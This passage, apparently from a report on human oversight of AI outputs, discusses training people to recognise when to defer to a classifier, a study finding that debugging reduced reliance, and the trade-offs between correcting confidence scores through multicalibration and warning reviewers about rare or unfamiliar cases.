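Notes on individual cases require software that can recognise the weak groups, but people can be taught to recognise them instead. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a training phase in which a person answers an example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and sees what similar cases have in common. The person then writes down a lesson about when to trust the AI on such cases.

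A program chooses the examples using a simple model of how people learn. The model assumes that people start with a general rule for when to rely on the AI, such as relying on it when they are unsure. After seeing an example, they apply its lesson to any case that seems similar enough and use the general rule for the rest. At each step, the program picks the example, and how large a region of similar cases its lesson should cover, to most reduce the errors the person and AI make together. It can also require that most cases in a region call for the same decision, so that the lesson doesn't mislead.

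The main experiment used questions about short passages of text. About half of the trainees correctly worked out where the AI tended to fail, and their performance improved. This result may exaggerate the benefit, because people who are good at spotting a pattern may also be good at answering the questions. The rest didn't learn the lesson, even with examples chosen to teach it.

Letting people look for an AI's weaknesses themselves can do harm. In a study of 234 people, *To Err Is AI!* (He, 2024) tested whether debugging an AI system, by critically examining its performance, would help people rely on it appropriately. Debugging didn't help, and people relied on the AI less afterwards. The paper suggests that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have put them off. They seem to have learned that the AI made mistakes without learning to tell which answers to reject.

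### Regimes that are unknown, rare or new

If nobody knows which kinds of case have misleading scores, correcting the scores has an advantage over warning overseers. The company can give the multicalibration algorithm a very large collection of groups, such as every combination of up to four features, without knowing which ones matter. Searching that collection can be extremely slow, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that in general the search is as hard as a notoriously difficult problem in machine learning. Local correction doesn't need a list of groups. Either method could correct a region like those in Qwen3-8B's answers, which mixed several subjects, even if the overseer didn't understand what the cases had in common.

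A note or a lesson works only if people can recognise the kind of case it describes. Mozannar and colleagues' program can find regions automatically, but the trainees still have to see what the examples share. Both also need outcomes from the unknown regime, and random audits may be the only way to get them.

When a kind of case is known but rare, a warning needs much less data than a corrected score. Suppose the company has checked 20 customs drafts marked 97% and found six errors. The true accuracy could be from about 50% to 85%, so the company can't replace the 97% with a precise figure. But six errors in 20 would be almost impossible if the 97% were right, which is reason enough to warn reviewers.

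The company can send every customs draft to reviewers, so it may not need to rely on how they react to a warning. At the costs used earlier, checking all 50 customs drafts would cost 75, while missing their 15 errors would cost 150. This works because customs drafts are rare and easy to identify. If half of all drafts had the same accuracy, checking them would still be worthwhile, but the company might not have enough reviewers. People can also start to ignore frequent warnings, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend reserving notes for common or serious failures.

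The company can't calculate a correction for inputs unlike anything it has tested, because it has no outcomes for them. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* lists robustness to distribution shift among the uses of multicalibration, but a correction can make scores robust only to new mixtures of the kinds of case that the tested groups represent. A draft about a customs rule introduced last week would get the same 70% as other customs drafts, even if the AI knew nothing about the rule.

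Signals that flag unfamiliar inputs can still work in this situation because they don't need outcomes. They can prompt a person to check an input, but they can't show how likely the output is to be wrong. They are also safer to use for warnings than for endorsements. An app that endorsed every recording that passed Park and colleagues' test would endorse 54% of the recordings from the other stethoscope, although the classifier was right on only 2% of recordings from that device.
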